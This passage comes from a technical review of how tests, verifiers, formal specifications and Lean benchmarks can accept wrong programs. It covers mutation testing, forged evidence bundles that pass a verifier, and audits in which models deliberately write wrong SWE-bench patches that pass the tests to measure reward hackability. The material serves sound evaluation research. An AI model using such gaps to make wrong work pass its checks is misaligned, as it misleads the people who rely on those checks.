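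Two years later, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set out both assumptions formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. In their version, the tester doesn't yet know whether the program, P, is correct. Suppose that P gives the right answer on every test, and that the tests distinguish P from every nearby program that behaves differently. If P were wrong, by the competent programmer hypothesis some nearby program Q would be correct. Q would behave differently from P, so their answers would differ on at least one test. But this is impossible because both would give the right answer on every test, so P must be correct.

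Testers usually can't try every nearby program because there are far too many, so they try only the mutants, which are the nearest ones, and rely on the coupling effect for the rest. Budd and colleagues proved that, under certain restrictions, trying only the mutants is enough for decision tables, which are simple programs that look up what to do from a list of yes-or-no conditions. One restriction is that every rule in the table must lead to a different set of actions.

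They also gave an example in which coupling fails without that restriction. One program takes four yes-or-no answers and acts if answers 1 and 3 match. Another acts if answers 2 and 4 match. The two programs agree on eight of the 16 possible inputs. A test suite made of those eight inputs catches every mutant of the first program, but it would also accept the second program in place of the first, even though the second is wrong on the other eight inputs.

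The competent programmer hypothesis may also fit language models less well than it fits people. A model that misreads the request can write tidy code for a different task, and that code may differ greatly from any correct program.

### Evidence from real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested the coupling effect on 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they had the faulty code, the corrected code and at least one test that exposed the fault. They made about 230,000 mutants of the corrected code and ran two test suites on them, identical except that one included a test that exposed the fault. If adding that test caught at least one more mutant, they counted the fault as coupled to the mutants.

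By this standard, 73% of the faults were coupled. For the other 95, developers could add a test that exposed a real fault and see no change in the mutation score. Better change rules would have helped with 32 of these. In one, the programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and the usual rules don't swap one search function for the other. No obvious rule could imitate the remaining 63, nearly 18% of all the faults. In 37 of those, the fix was to modify or rewrite the algorithm. In another, the code checked whether u × v was zero when it should have checked whether u or v was zero. The two conditions differ when both numbers are so small that the computer rounds their product to zero.

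Some of the coupling came from running more code. In 222 of the 480 comparisons, the extra test ran statements that no other test had run, and it caught 28 additional mutants on average. In the other 258, it caught only two additional mutants on average, and in about 40% of those it caught none. A suite can therefore become able to detect a real fault with little or no change in its score.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and compared those that exposed a given fault with those that missed it. They counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that exposed the fault had significantly higher mutation scores.

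This comparison did not control for the number of tests. A large suite tends to catch more mutants and expose more faults than a small one, so mutation score and fault detection could rise together even if the score added no information beyond suite size. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) controlled for suite size, using four C programs and five Java programs, and found a weak correlation between the two. The paper's list of programs contains 301 real faults, although a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 420.

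Even so, the suites with the highest scores found significantly more faults than randomly chosen suites of the same size. Both results can be true because Papadakis and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. Most of the score therefore comes from mutants unrelated to those faults, but a tester who writes tests for the accepted mutants will still catch some faults.

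Later studies found similar results. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 144 real faults with 32,002 mutants made using 31 change rules. About 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault, and 51% of the faults had at least one such mutant. A study presented at the software testing conference ICST (2022) found that coupling mostly holds, but that the faults without a coupled mutant usually had small fixes. The usual rules can therefore miss even small faults.

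The evidence supports using mutants to find gaps in a suite and, to some extent, to compare suites of similar size. It does not support treating a mutation score of 90% as a 10% false-acceptance rate on real mistakes. The study of online judges showed that even a suite with a perfect score can accept wrong programs.

### Equivalent and duplicate mutants

Equivalent mutants always pass, so leaving them in the count makes a suite look worse than it is. Budd and colleagues explained that no procedure can find all of them in every program, because no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically. For the same reason, no procedure can always generate tests that catch every non-equivalent mutant. If one could, running its tests on a mutant would show whether that mutant was equivalent.

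Even for a small change, it can be hard to tell whether the altered program behaves differently from the original. Replacing "if A" with "if A and B" makes no difference if B is true whenever A is. Checking this can be as hard as any question about programs, depending on A and B.

Many individual mutants are easier to judge. A mutant isn't equivalent to the original if their outputs differ on even one input, and it is equivalent if a compiler turns both into identical machine code. People have to judge many of the rest. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sampled 1,437 mutants made by 15 methods. The existing tests caught 860, and two researchers each spent about 13 hours independently examining the other 577.

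Researchers often save this work by assuming that equivalent mutants are rare. Just and colleagues left them in because they were only comparing suites on the same mutants, and any equivalent ones lowered both scores. The assumption matters more when someone wants the rate itself. If s is the score with equivalent mutants included and e is the share of mutants that are equivalent, the corrected false-acceptance rate is

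a = (1 − s − e) / (1 − e)

For one set of mutants written by the language model DeepSeek-V3, Wang and colleagues report a mutation score of 74.9%, and 6 of the 96 mutants they sampled were equivalent. Excluding equivalent mutants lowers the false-acceptance rate from 25.1% to about 20%, but this estimate is approximate because it depends on only six mutants. In a separate sample of mutants from the same set that had passed the tests, 12 of 95 were equivalent, which gives a corrected rate of about 23%.

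Duplicates with identical text are easy to remove. Mutants that look different but behave the same, such as x > 18 and x >= 19 for integer x, are harder to identify because whether two programs are equivalent is undecidable. Testers can group mutants that fail exactly the same tests, much as Luo and colleagues did with wrong contest programs. But accepted mutants fail no tests, so they would all be in one group whatever their faults, and separating them takes a larger test suite.

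### Mutants written by language models

Language models can make changes that the usual rules don't cover, such as calling a similar but wrong function. Companies already use them for this. Wang and colleagues describe language models as pivotal to Meta's deployment of mutation testing.

Wang and colleagues used 851 real Java bugs, 605 from open-source projects and 246 from programming contests, to test whether such mutants resemble real faults more closely. They mutated the corrected code for each bug and ran the existing tests. They counted a mutant as coupled to the bug if at least one test that exposes the bug also caught the mutant.

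The table compares two rule-based tools, PIT and Major, with three ways of prompting DeepSeek-V3. LLMorpheus, built by Tip and colleagues, hides a fragment of code and prompts the model to fill the gap. BugFarm uses a small model to choose which lines to change. LLMut, designed by Wang and colleagues, includes six real bugs from another collection as examples in its prompt.

| Source of mutants | Mutants accepted by the tests | Mutants coupled to the bug | Bugs with a matching mutant | Mutants that don't compile |
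|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 45.9% | 23.5% | 40.1% | 0% |
| Major | 47.9% | 38.9% | 66.9% | 3% |
| BugFarm | 21.3% | 48.0% | 58.9% | 22.5% |
| LLMorpheus | 24.1% | 52.0% | 69.3% | 31.9% |
| LLMut | 25.1% | 50.8% | 91.1% | 22.4% |

The tests are the same in every row, but the share of mutants they accept ranges from 21% to 48%. A mutation score is therefore hard to interpret unless you know how the mutants were made.

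LLMut's clearest advantage is that it produced a matching mutant for 91% of the bugs, compared with 67% for Major. The models might have seen the older bugs in training, but the contest bugs date from March to June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends. With GPT-4o, LLMut matched 208 of those 246 bugs, while Major matched 138. BugFarm matched fewer bugs than Major, so the prompt matters as well as the model.

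The difference in coupling is harder to interpret because a mutant can count as coupled only if the tests catch it, and the tests catch more of the mutants written by models. Among caught mutants, about 75% of Major's and 68% of LLMut's were coupled to the bug. Close imitations, which fail exactly the tests that expose the bug, were uncommon for both, at 9.6% of Major's mutants and 11.2% of LLMut's. So these models imitated more of the bugs, but their typical mutant was not a much closer copy.

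Models also produce more unusable mutants. Between a fifth and a third of DeepSeek-V3's mutants didn't compile, and 4.5% to 7.5% were duplicates. Major generated each mutant in less than a tenth of a second, while prompting a model took between 2.5 and 7 seconds. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may produce fewer unusable mutants.

A tester can also show the model the existing tests and ask for mutants that those tests will miss. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, adding the tests to the prompt made the mutants slightly less like real bugs. But Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, found that a model exposed weaknesses in a test suite far more effectively when it was shown the tests. Kiele used larger test suites to confirm that the surviving mutants were real bugs. In *Test vs Mutant* (2026), models alternate between writing tests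 to catch the mutants and writing new mutants to get past the tests.

Mutants written to target gaps in a test suite are useful for improving the suite but unsuitable for estimating how often it accepts wrong programs, because the share that pass depends largely on how well their author targeted those gaps.

### Disabling the checker's own rules

Mutation can also show whether a checker's tests would fail if the checker stopped enforcing one of its rules. The tester alters the checker itself, then runs the tests its developers wrote.

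Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, tested the test suite of a program that verifies evidence bundles. A bundle contains evaluation results and the data behind them. The verifier recalculates the headline figures from the data and refuses the bundle if they don't match or it finds another problem. Its code contained 112 statements that each recorded a reason for refusal. Hill disabled these one at a time, and after each change ran 114 tests, checked that the verifier still accepted a valid bundle, and tried 16 bundles it should refuse.

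The tests detected 37 of the 112 changes, a score of 33%. The other 75 rules could have stopped working without causing a test to fail. The score measures how well the tests would detect an accidental break in one of these rules. It doesn't mean that the verifier accepted two thirds of bad bundles, because all 112 rules were present in normal use.

The 16 bad bundles alone exposed only 10 of the disabled rules. They could have exposed at most 16, because each bundle can reveal the loss of only one rule. If two rules both reject a bundle, disabling one leaves the other to reject it.

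Hill had already found four ways to get a false bundle accepted. One was to capitalize the severity label "Critical". The verifier gave unfamiliar labels a weight of zero, so a bundle with three failed security cases could report a vulnerability score of zero. Three of the four forgeries got around the same kinds of rules as some of the 75 unprotected ones. The fourth worked because nobody had written a rule to stop it, and disabling existing rules can't reveal a missing one.

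Repairing the four defects hardly changed the score. The repairs added seven refusal statements, most of them untested, and the tests then detected 39 of 119 changes. Hill then wrote 75 tests, one for each rule unprotected at the start, and the count rose to 112. As Hill points out, most of that increase was inevitable, since each new test was designed to fail when a particular rule was missing. Hill also wrote the verifier, the tests and the mutation script, so the figures describe one system measured by its own developer.

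One run had wrongly produced a perfect score because two tests were already failing before Hill disabled anything, and the script counted any failure as a detected change. The script now runs the unaltered verifier first and stops if any test fails.

Rearranging the code can raise the score too. Moving four of the refusal statements into one shared function did not change the unaltered verifier's test results, but it left three fewer rules to disable. Disabling the shared rule broke all four refusals at once, so the tests caught it easily.

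The tests eventually detected all 143 changes that Hill counted after excluding three statements that no bundle could reach. An outside engineer then replaced a file in a bundle with a link to a file stored elsewhere, and the verifier accepted the bundle. The verifier had no rule against such links, so none of the changes could have disabled one.

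## Testing a formal specification for what it lets through

A formal specification states in a precise language what a program must do, and a program verifier tries to prove that the program does it. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, whereas a test suite tries a limited number. But the proof shows only that the program meets the specification, so if the specification is too weak, for example because it is missing a rule, a wrong program can pass with a valid proof.

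### What a program verifier proves

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs the code must handle, and the postcondition describes what must be true when the code finishes. A verifier turns the code and both conditions into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to show that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition. For code with loops, the programmer usually has to add loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop.

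*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the input-result pairs that a program can produce from those that its specification allows. A proof shows that the specification allows every pair the program can produce, but it doesn't show what else the specification allows.

Researchers call a specification vacuous if it allows everything. An empty postcondition has this effect because it accepts any result. A precondition that no input can meet has the same effect because no program can then violate the specification.

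Vacuous specifications are common. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 Java program specifications that had passed a verifier, some written by two older rule-based tools and the rest by six language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group were the original program with no annotations. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code, so the proof was about a different program.

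### An example: the larger of two numbers

Suppose a program must return the larger of x and y, but its postcondition requires only that the result is at least x and at least y. For inputs 2 and 3, the correct result is 3. The table shows whether five wrong results pass this postcondition, first as written and then with an extra clause.

| Wrong result | result ≥ x and result ≥ y | Also: result equals x or y |
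|---|---|---|
| 0 | rejected | rejected |
| 2 | rejected | rejected |
| 4 | accepted | rejected |
| 5 | accepted | rejected |
| 7 | accepted | rejected |

The weak postcondition accepts three of the five wrong outputs, a false-acceptance rate of 60%. As with planted errors, this rate applies only to this set. Adding the clause "result equals x or y" reduces the rate to zero. The original clauses are still necessary, because the new clause alone would accept 2.

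A program that returns |x| + |y| meets the weak postcondition for every pair of whole numbers, so a verifier could prove that the program meets the specification even though it returns 5 for the inputs 2 and 3.

### Altering the program

Researchers have automated this kind of test in two ways. One is mutation analysis, which makes altered copies of the program, called mutants, and checks whether they still verify against the specification. FormalBench, a benchmark in which models write specifications for 700 Java methods, uses this approach. Its completeness rate is a mutation score for the specification, the share of mutants that fail verification.

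Misu and colleagues illustrate the rate with a small method called changeCase, which swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model had written a specification for it with two faults. The precondition excluded valid characters such as + and ~. The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so a program could turn b into Q and return any character for B. The table compares this specification with an empty one and an exact one.

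| Specification | Completeness rate | Mutants that fail, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.09 | 3 |
| Written by the model | 0.36 | 12 |
| Exact result for every case | 0.94 | 31 |

The empty specification allows every result, so it can't catch any mutants. It scores 0.09 only because FormalBench counts any failed proof as a caught mutant, and the verifier, OpenJML, couldn't prove that a value in the altered code stayed within its permitted range. The empty specification's true false-acceptance rate is 100%, not the 91% that the score implies. The exact specification scores 0.94 because the two mutants it misses are equivalent to the original program.

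The same artefact hides the effect of repairs. Removing the faulty precondition fixes one of the model's two mistakes but raises the score only from 0.36 to 0.39. The increase comes from one more mutant, which also fails only because of a range check.

Misu and colleagues also tried to calculate the completeness rate for a sample of 100 specifications, but only 55 verified under FormalBench's settings. The postcondition had ruled out only 27% of the mutants counted as caught. The prover ran out of time on 32%, and the other 40% failed for different reasons within the altered code. Even so, across the 55 specifications, the rate had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of completeness, compared with 0.45 for a measure that Misu and colleagues had designed. The completeness rate can therefore help to compare specifications, but subtracting it from one doesn't give a reliable false-acceptance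 rate.

Comparing models by this rate can also be misleading, because the rate covers only specifications that verify. CodeLlama-34B scored 100% for completeness, but its success rate was 0.1%, or about one method in the whole benchmark.

*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses altered programs to strengthen specifications for real C code. It shows a language model the altered programs that still verify and prompts it for a specification that would exclude them. The system proved 1,022 of 1,421 target properties in open-source programs, compared with 883 for the coding agent Codex. It also counts an altered program as caught when the proof fails. Mistakes from this only make the system stop strengthening a specification too early, but in a published rate they make the specification look stronger than it is.

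### Altering the result

The other approach, output mutation, changes the program's outputs but not the program. Huang and colleagues use it for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A language model generates inputs, the system runs the program on them, and the model then generates wrong results to replace the real ones. The system turns the specification into an ordinary function that returns true or false and runs it on each input with its wrong result. This needs no new proofs, so prover timeouts can't affect the score.

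One of their examples extends the problem of finding the larger number to a whole array. The program should return the largest element, or −1 if the array is empty. A weak specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. For the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts 99 for an empty array, so it rejects only one of the four wrong results. Adding a requirement that the result for a non-empty array be one of its elements raises this to three of the four. The specification still accepts 99 because it has no rule for empty arrays.

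Altered results can expose weaknesses in a reference specification too. One program in the study searches a list for a name and returns true if it finds the name. The dataset's own specification requires a match to exist if the program returns true but requires nothing if it returns false, so a program that always returned false would satisfy it. This specification rejected only two of eight wrong results.

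An earlier training method, ReForm, gives a model full marks if its specification is provably at least as strong as the reference. On this task, ReForm accepted a specification that added a rule for the first item in the list and that rejected five of the eight wrong results. Huang and colleagues trained a model to write specifications that reject more wrong results, and its specification for this task rejected all eight.

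A specification that rejects wrong results is useful only if it also accepts correct ones. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a model to write specifications that reject wrong results, without first requiring the specifications to verify. They rejected 29.4% of wrong results, compared with 22.2% under the full method, but fewer of the specifications verified than before any reinforcement learning.

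*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on all 164 HumanEval tasks. The models wrote specifications for Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs. To pass, a specification had to accept every correct result in a large test set and reject ten wrong results produced by altered versions of the reference program. The share that passed ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

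These figures partly measure the difficulty of finding proofs. For a correct result to count as accepted, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to prove that the result met the specification. With specifications written by people, it proved this for every correct result on only 30.49% of the tasks. As Yang and colleagues point out, a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed attempt may be due to either the specification or the prover.

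For every model, the specifications that accepted all the correct results also passed the second stage, so testing them on wrong results didn't change the scores. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such specifications are usually precise. The second stage may also have been too lenient. No proof was needed when Gemini judged that a specification rejected a wrong result, and when Gemini judged that a specification accepted one but couldn't prove it, the specification still passed. The matching scores are therefore weak evidence that these specifications let no wrong results through.

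### Separate scores for preconditions and postconditions

Misu and colleagues built Spec-Harness, a system that gives a specification four scores. A single score wouldn't show a model or a programmer which part of the specification to repair.

| Score | Tested on | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | correct results | the postcondition rejects correct results |
| Postcondition completeness | wrong results | the specification accepts wrong results |
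| Precondition correctness | valid inputs | the precondition excludes valid inputs |
| Precondition completeness | inputs on which the program fails | the precondition allows those inputs |

For each test, Spec-Harness replaces the program with a few lines that fix the input and, where needed, the result. The verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds and, separately, that it doesn't. If neither proof succeeds, Spec-Harness leaves the case out of the score, which avoids the artefact that produced the 0.09.

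Suppose a tester tries the model's changeCase specification on b, B and +, with C and 7 as wrong results for each. The precondition allows b and B but not +, so precondition correctness is two out of three. The specification accepts all three correct results, but it accepts the one for + only because the postcondition doesn't apply to inputs that the precondition excludes. Of the six wrong input-output pairs, the specification rejects only the one that turns b into 7, so postcondition completeness is one out of six. Precondition completeness has no score because the program doesn't fail on any character.

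Removing the precondition would raise precondition correctness to three out of three and leave postcondition completeness at one out of six. The tester would know that the precondition was fixed and the postcondition still needed work. The specification accepts five of the six wrong results, which is a false-acceptance rate for this small set. The five include the wrong results for +, because the specification allows any result on an input that its precondition excludes.

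Misu and colleagues applied the four scores to nearly all of the specifications they collected. They found that 65.2% of the specifications reached their 75% threshold on correct results, but only 40.1% reached it on wrong results, and 35.6% reached it on both.

The rule-based tool Houdini had the highest verification rate, 94.2% on one benchmark, but only 2% of its specifications there met both thresholds. Houdini starts with many candidate conditions and removes those the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. Among Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, 90.7% excluded every valid input.

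The scores also help models write better specifications. When Misu and colleagues gave the scores to Codex as feedback, the share of tasks on which it met both thresholds rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark, measured on tests it had not seen. Claude Code's share rose from 52% to 62%, but stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and the share of its specifications that verified fell from 86% to 74%.

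The four scores don't replace human judgement. Two PhD students judged whether each of 100 verified specifications was adequate, and their verdict matched the two-threshold rule for 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs, which the two postcondition scores don't measure directly.

### When several results are correct

Altering a program's correct result is certain to produce a wrong one only if there is no other correct answer. Otherwise, the test can make a good specification look weak. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must return a position at which a number occurs in a sorted array. In the array 1, 4, 4, 6, counting from zero, the number 4 occurs at positions 1 and 2. If the program returns 2 and a tester changes this to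 1, a good specification will accept the altered result, even though the tester expects it to be rejected.

Such false alarms inflate the false-acceptance rate and can lead a team to tighten the specification until it rejects correct programs. Testing with altered programs (mutants) has the same problem, since a mutant that returns 1 differs from the original but is still correct. Huang and colleagues limit their method to programs that always return the same result for the same input, but this doesn't help here because the program always returns 2 even though the request also allows 1. Their scores measure how closely a specification fits the program, and the program may allow fewer results than the user's request does.

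Faria and colleagues instead use tests that list the acceptable results. Dafny checks these tests without running the program. Using only the specification, it tries to prove that every result the specification allows is on the list. In the search example, the test requires the result to be 1 or 2, so neither answer makes the test fail.

If the task is to return the larger of 2 and 3, the corresponding test would be to prove from the postcondition that the result must be 3. The weak postcondition fails this test because it also allows 4, 5 and every larger number. With the extra clause, only 3 is allowed, so the proof succeeds. A successful proof rules out every wrong result for that input, while the earlier table covered only five wrong results.

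A postcondition that is too strong would pass these tests. In one case, the program had to return any position of a number in an unsorted array, but a model wrote a postcondition that required the first position. The program always returned the first position, so Dafny verified it. To catch such mistakes, Faria and colleagues add tests that should fail. For the array 3, 2, 1, 3, one such test requires the position of 3 to be 0. If Dafny proves this, the postcondition wrongly excludes the other correct answer.

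Faria and colleagues tried the method on 110 Dafny programs and compared the models' specifications with ones written by experts. The two were logically equivalent for 106 programs. Of the other four specifications, three had a precondition that was too weak and one had a postcondition that was too strong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four when given the tests that should fail. The ordinary tests had helped earlier in the process. In 7 of 165 failed attempts the team examined, the program verified and only these tests revealed a weak or missing postcondition.

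The method depends on someone knowing every acceptable result for each test input, and its results apply only to those inputs. A test can also fail because the prover needs a hint. In the search example, Dafny needs an extra line stating that positions 1 and 2 both contain 4.

### Formal statements of mathematical problems

Mathematical benchmarks can have the same weakness. In many of them, a model receives a problem written in the formal language Lean and must produce a proof. A small trusted program called the kernel checks the proof. The formal statement serves as the specification, and its hypotheses work like preconditions. If someone translated the problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof may not solve the original problem.

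*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives several examples. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a certain kind of subgroup for some prime number p. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime, so choosing p = 1 makes the problem trivial.

Another problem, from the benchmark CombiBench, concerns a repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But in Lean every sequence has a period of zero, because shifting it by zero places changes nothing. No sequence could meet this hypothesis, so a model could derive a contradiction from it and prove anything. Houdini's preconditions had the same flaw. The CombiBench team has since corrected the formal version of the problem.

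A formal statement can be weaker than intended without anyone noticing until a model proves it. For example, the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of problem 124 in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof revealed that this version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults on a larger scale by running automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Half of the proven findings, 199, are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model might be able to cite one instead of proving the result.

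Another 79 findings are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. A false statement makes the problem impossible to solve, but it doesn't let wrong answers through.

Most of the remaining findings are warnings that need human judgement. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 when both are natural numbers. A statement that doesn't exclude such cases may mean something different from the original problem. The team labelled 55 of these warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 justified.

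The total also counts 74 findings twice, because two of the versions contain identical statements. Dividing 4,833 by the 10,318 problems in the audit would therefore not give the share of faulty problems, let alone a false-acceptance rate.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also measured how some faults affect scores. They corrected 20 problems that proven faults had made impossible. Two small models had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, correcting weak statements lowered the pass rates. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, their effects partly cancel out, so its overall score could look plausible.

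The audit also describes a bug in the proof-checking software that correcting the problem statements wouldn't have fixed. Versions of Lean before 4.20 could report success for a proof that the kernel had never checked, and this affected at least three solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

Language models can help find bad translations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both with extended reasoning, found 87% and 91% of the known errors, but only 30% and 24% of their reports were correct.

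Bad translations matter even more when software writes the formal statements. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. About 15.5% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

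## Searching for wrong outputs that pass

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, awards points to contestants who find false acceptances. Under its original rules, the site runs each program on only 2 to 10 preliminary tests during a contest, which usually leave out the largest inputs and the unusual cases. Contestants whose own program has passed can read the passing programs of rivals in their group of about 20 if they first give up the right to resubmit their own. Anyone who submits an input that makes a rival's program fail gains 100 points, and the rival loses the points for that problem. A contestant whose attempt fails loses 50 points. When the contest ends, the site reruns the remaining programs on a full set of tests.

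Codeforces calls a successful attempt a hack. According to a guide by the user qwexd, the site compares the program's answer on the submitted input with that of the organisers' own solution, and adds the inputs from hacks to the tests for everyone. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that searches for hacks. They count an input as a hack only if it obeys the problem's constraints, the reference solution passes on it, and the program under attack fails. Without the first condition, a forbidden input could make a correct program look wrong.

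*Codehacks* is a dataset of such inputs. By November 2024, Codeforces users had made just over a million attempts, of which 393,382 (39%) had succeeded, although the paper gives the rate as 42.1%. The dataset keeps the 288,617 successful inputs that the site provides in full, covering 5,578 problems. It includes the source code of only 2,196 broken programs, because the site doesn't allow crawlers to collect submissions.

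None of these figures is a false-acceptance rate. Contestants risk a penalty, so they attack programs they already suspect. The dataset also covers only problems with at least one successful hack, so every problem in it had incomplete tests. The inputs are useful because each one exposed an error that the tests at the time had missed.

### What a search measures

Contestants on Codeforces start with an accepted program and look for an input that makes it fail. A searcher can instead start with the check and try to construct a wrong output that it accepts. This second procedure has four steps.

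1. Fix the searcher and its budget: which person or model will search, what they may see and how many attempts they get.
2. For each task, have the searcher construct wrong outputs, and run the check on them.
3. Confirm that each output that passes is wrong by running it beside the reference solution on the same inputs.
4. Divide the number of tasks with at least one confirmed find by the number of tasks searched.

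The result is the affected-task share for that searcher and budget, which is the share of tasks where the search found an apparently wrong output that passed the check. If all of those outputs really are wrong, this is a lower bound on the share of tasks where a wrong output could pass.

The share doesn't show how often wrong outputs pass in normal use, because the searcher was trying to produce them. When the search is instead for inputs that break existing programs, the count of broken programs gives a lower bound on w, the wrong share of accepted outputs, because contestants wrote those programs to solve the problem.

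### Agents that write inputs

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave this task to five coding agents. They used 106 problems from AtCoder, the contest site whose tests the earlier study of online judges had examined with random inputs. For each problem, an agent saw the statement and one correct solution, but not the programs being audited, and wrote up to 50 inputs.

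The team ran these inputs on 20,375 accepted programs. The agent built on GPT-5.4 exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%) across 74 of the 106 problems. The other four agents exposed between 514 and 597 each. Together, the five found 906 (4.4%), so each missed at least a third of the known errors. The earlier study found about 0.6% with random inputs, though on a different selection of programs.

The team rejected many apparent finds when it tried to confirm them. Of the 746 programs that the first agent's inputs flagged, the official tests had already caught 10 for running too slowly, and 7 didn't fail again. In 125 cases the expected answer was wrong, nearly always on the same problem, and 15 were only rounding differences. Across all five agents, the team kept 906 programs and discarded another 1,094 because every input that broke them violated the problem's constraints. People then checked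 a sample of 203 finds and overturned none.

Xie and colleagues also measured the agents' sensitivity on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected. The agents' inputs caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of these programs, compared with 93.6% for the official inputs under the same scoring. The agents would probably catch a smaller share of the wrong programs that AtCoder had accepted, because a good set of tests had already missed those errors.

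### Wrong patches for SWE-bench

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models write wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for quality. The tasks were the first 50 in the dataset, minus one whose reference fix didn't pass in Rajan's set-up, and came from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

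The searcher received the reported issue, the tests a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and was told not to reproduce that fix. It could propose up to three patches for each task, and Rajan ran those in which it had expressed enough confidence. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the searcher, Rajan ran 127 patches, and the search cost $1.43 across the 50 tasks.

Rajan first removed patches whose changed lines matched the reference fix apart from spacing, comments and one trivial difference in style. For the rest, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and noted which of those inputs the issue described. Rajan ran each script twice on the reference fix to discard unstable results, and once on each patch. Rajan counted a task as affected if at least one patch that passed the tests gave a different result from the reference fix.

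The table shows the results for Sonnet 4 and for three runs of the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The percentages for Sonnet 5.5 are averages.

| Searcher | Tasks with a passing patch | Affected tasks | Affected on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 32, 33, 31 | 28, 29, 28 (57.8%) | 12, 11, 9 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 22, 28, 22 | 14, 18, 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7, 3 (10.2%) |

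The tests were the same throughout, so the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% is due to the change of searcher. One run of Sonnet 5.5 doesn't find everything the model can find, even though the totals for its three runs were nearly identical. Of the 49 tasks, 35 were affected in at least one run. Rajan's counts imply that 21 of those turned up in all three runs, 8 in two and 6 in only one.

Without the comparison to the reference, Sonnet 4's rate would have been 14 out of 49, or 28.6%. On three of those tasks, the only "wrong" patches that passed were the reference fix itself. When the fix was hidden from Sonnet 5.5, it returned that fix in 28 of its 91 passing patches, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see the fix it had to avoid. It may have remembered the fixes from training, or the shortest patch that passes may be the right one.

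A patch that differs from the reference can still be a valid alternative, so the main rates may be too high by a stricter standard. The last column counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes. Human review of the Sonnet 4 patches also left 8 affected tasks (16.3%). Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5.

Rajan also searched 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. Of the 16 tasks that gave usable results, between 2 and 4 were affected. The exact number is unknown because that run saved only excerpts of the patches.

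### Why higher pass rates don't validate a search

If weak tests inflate scores, models should pass affected tasks more often than other tasks. Rajan checked this in the published results of 134 entries to SWE-bench. On the 28 tasks affected in Sonnet 5.5's first run, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. (The match with the 28.6% above is a coincidence.) The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 entries.

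That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because every entry attempted the same 49 tasks. If the affected tasks are easy, nearly every model will do better on them. A search also tends to pick out easy tasks, because it can find a wrong patch that passes only where the searcher can produce a passing patch at all. Sonnet 5.5 had passing patches on 32 tasks in that run, including all 28 affected ones. The gap for those 32 tasks is almost the same, 27.1 points, although the search found no wrong patches that passed on four of them.

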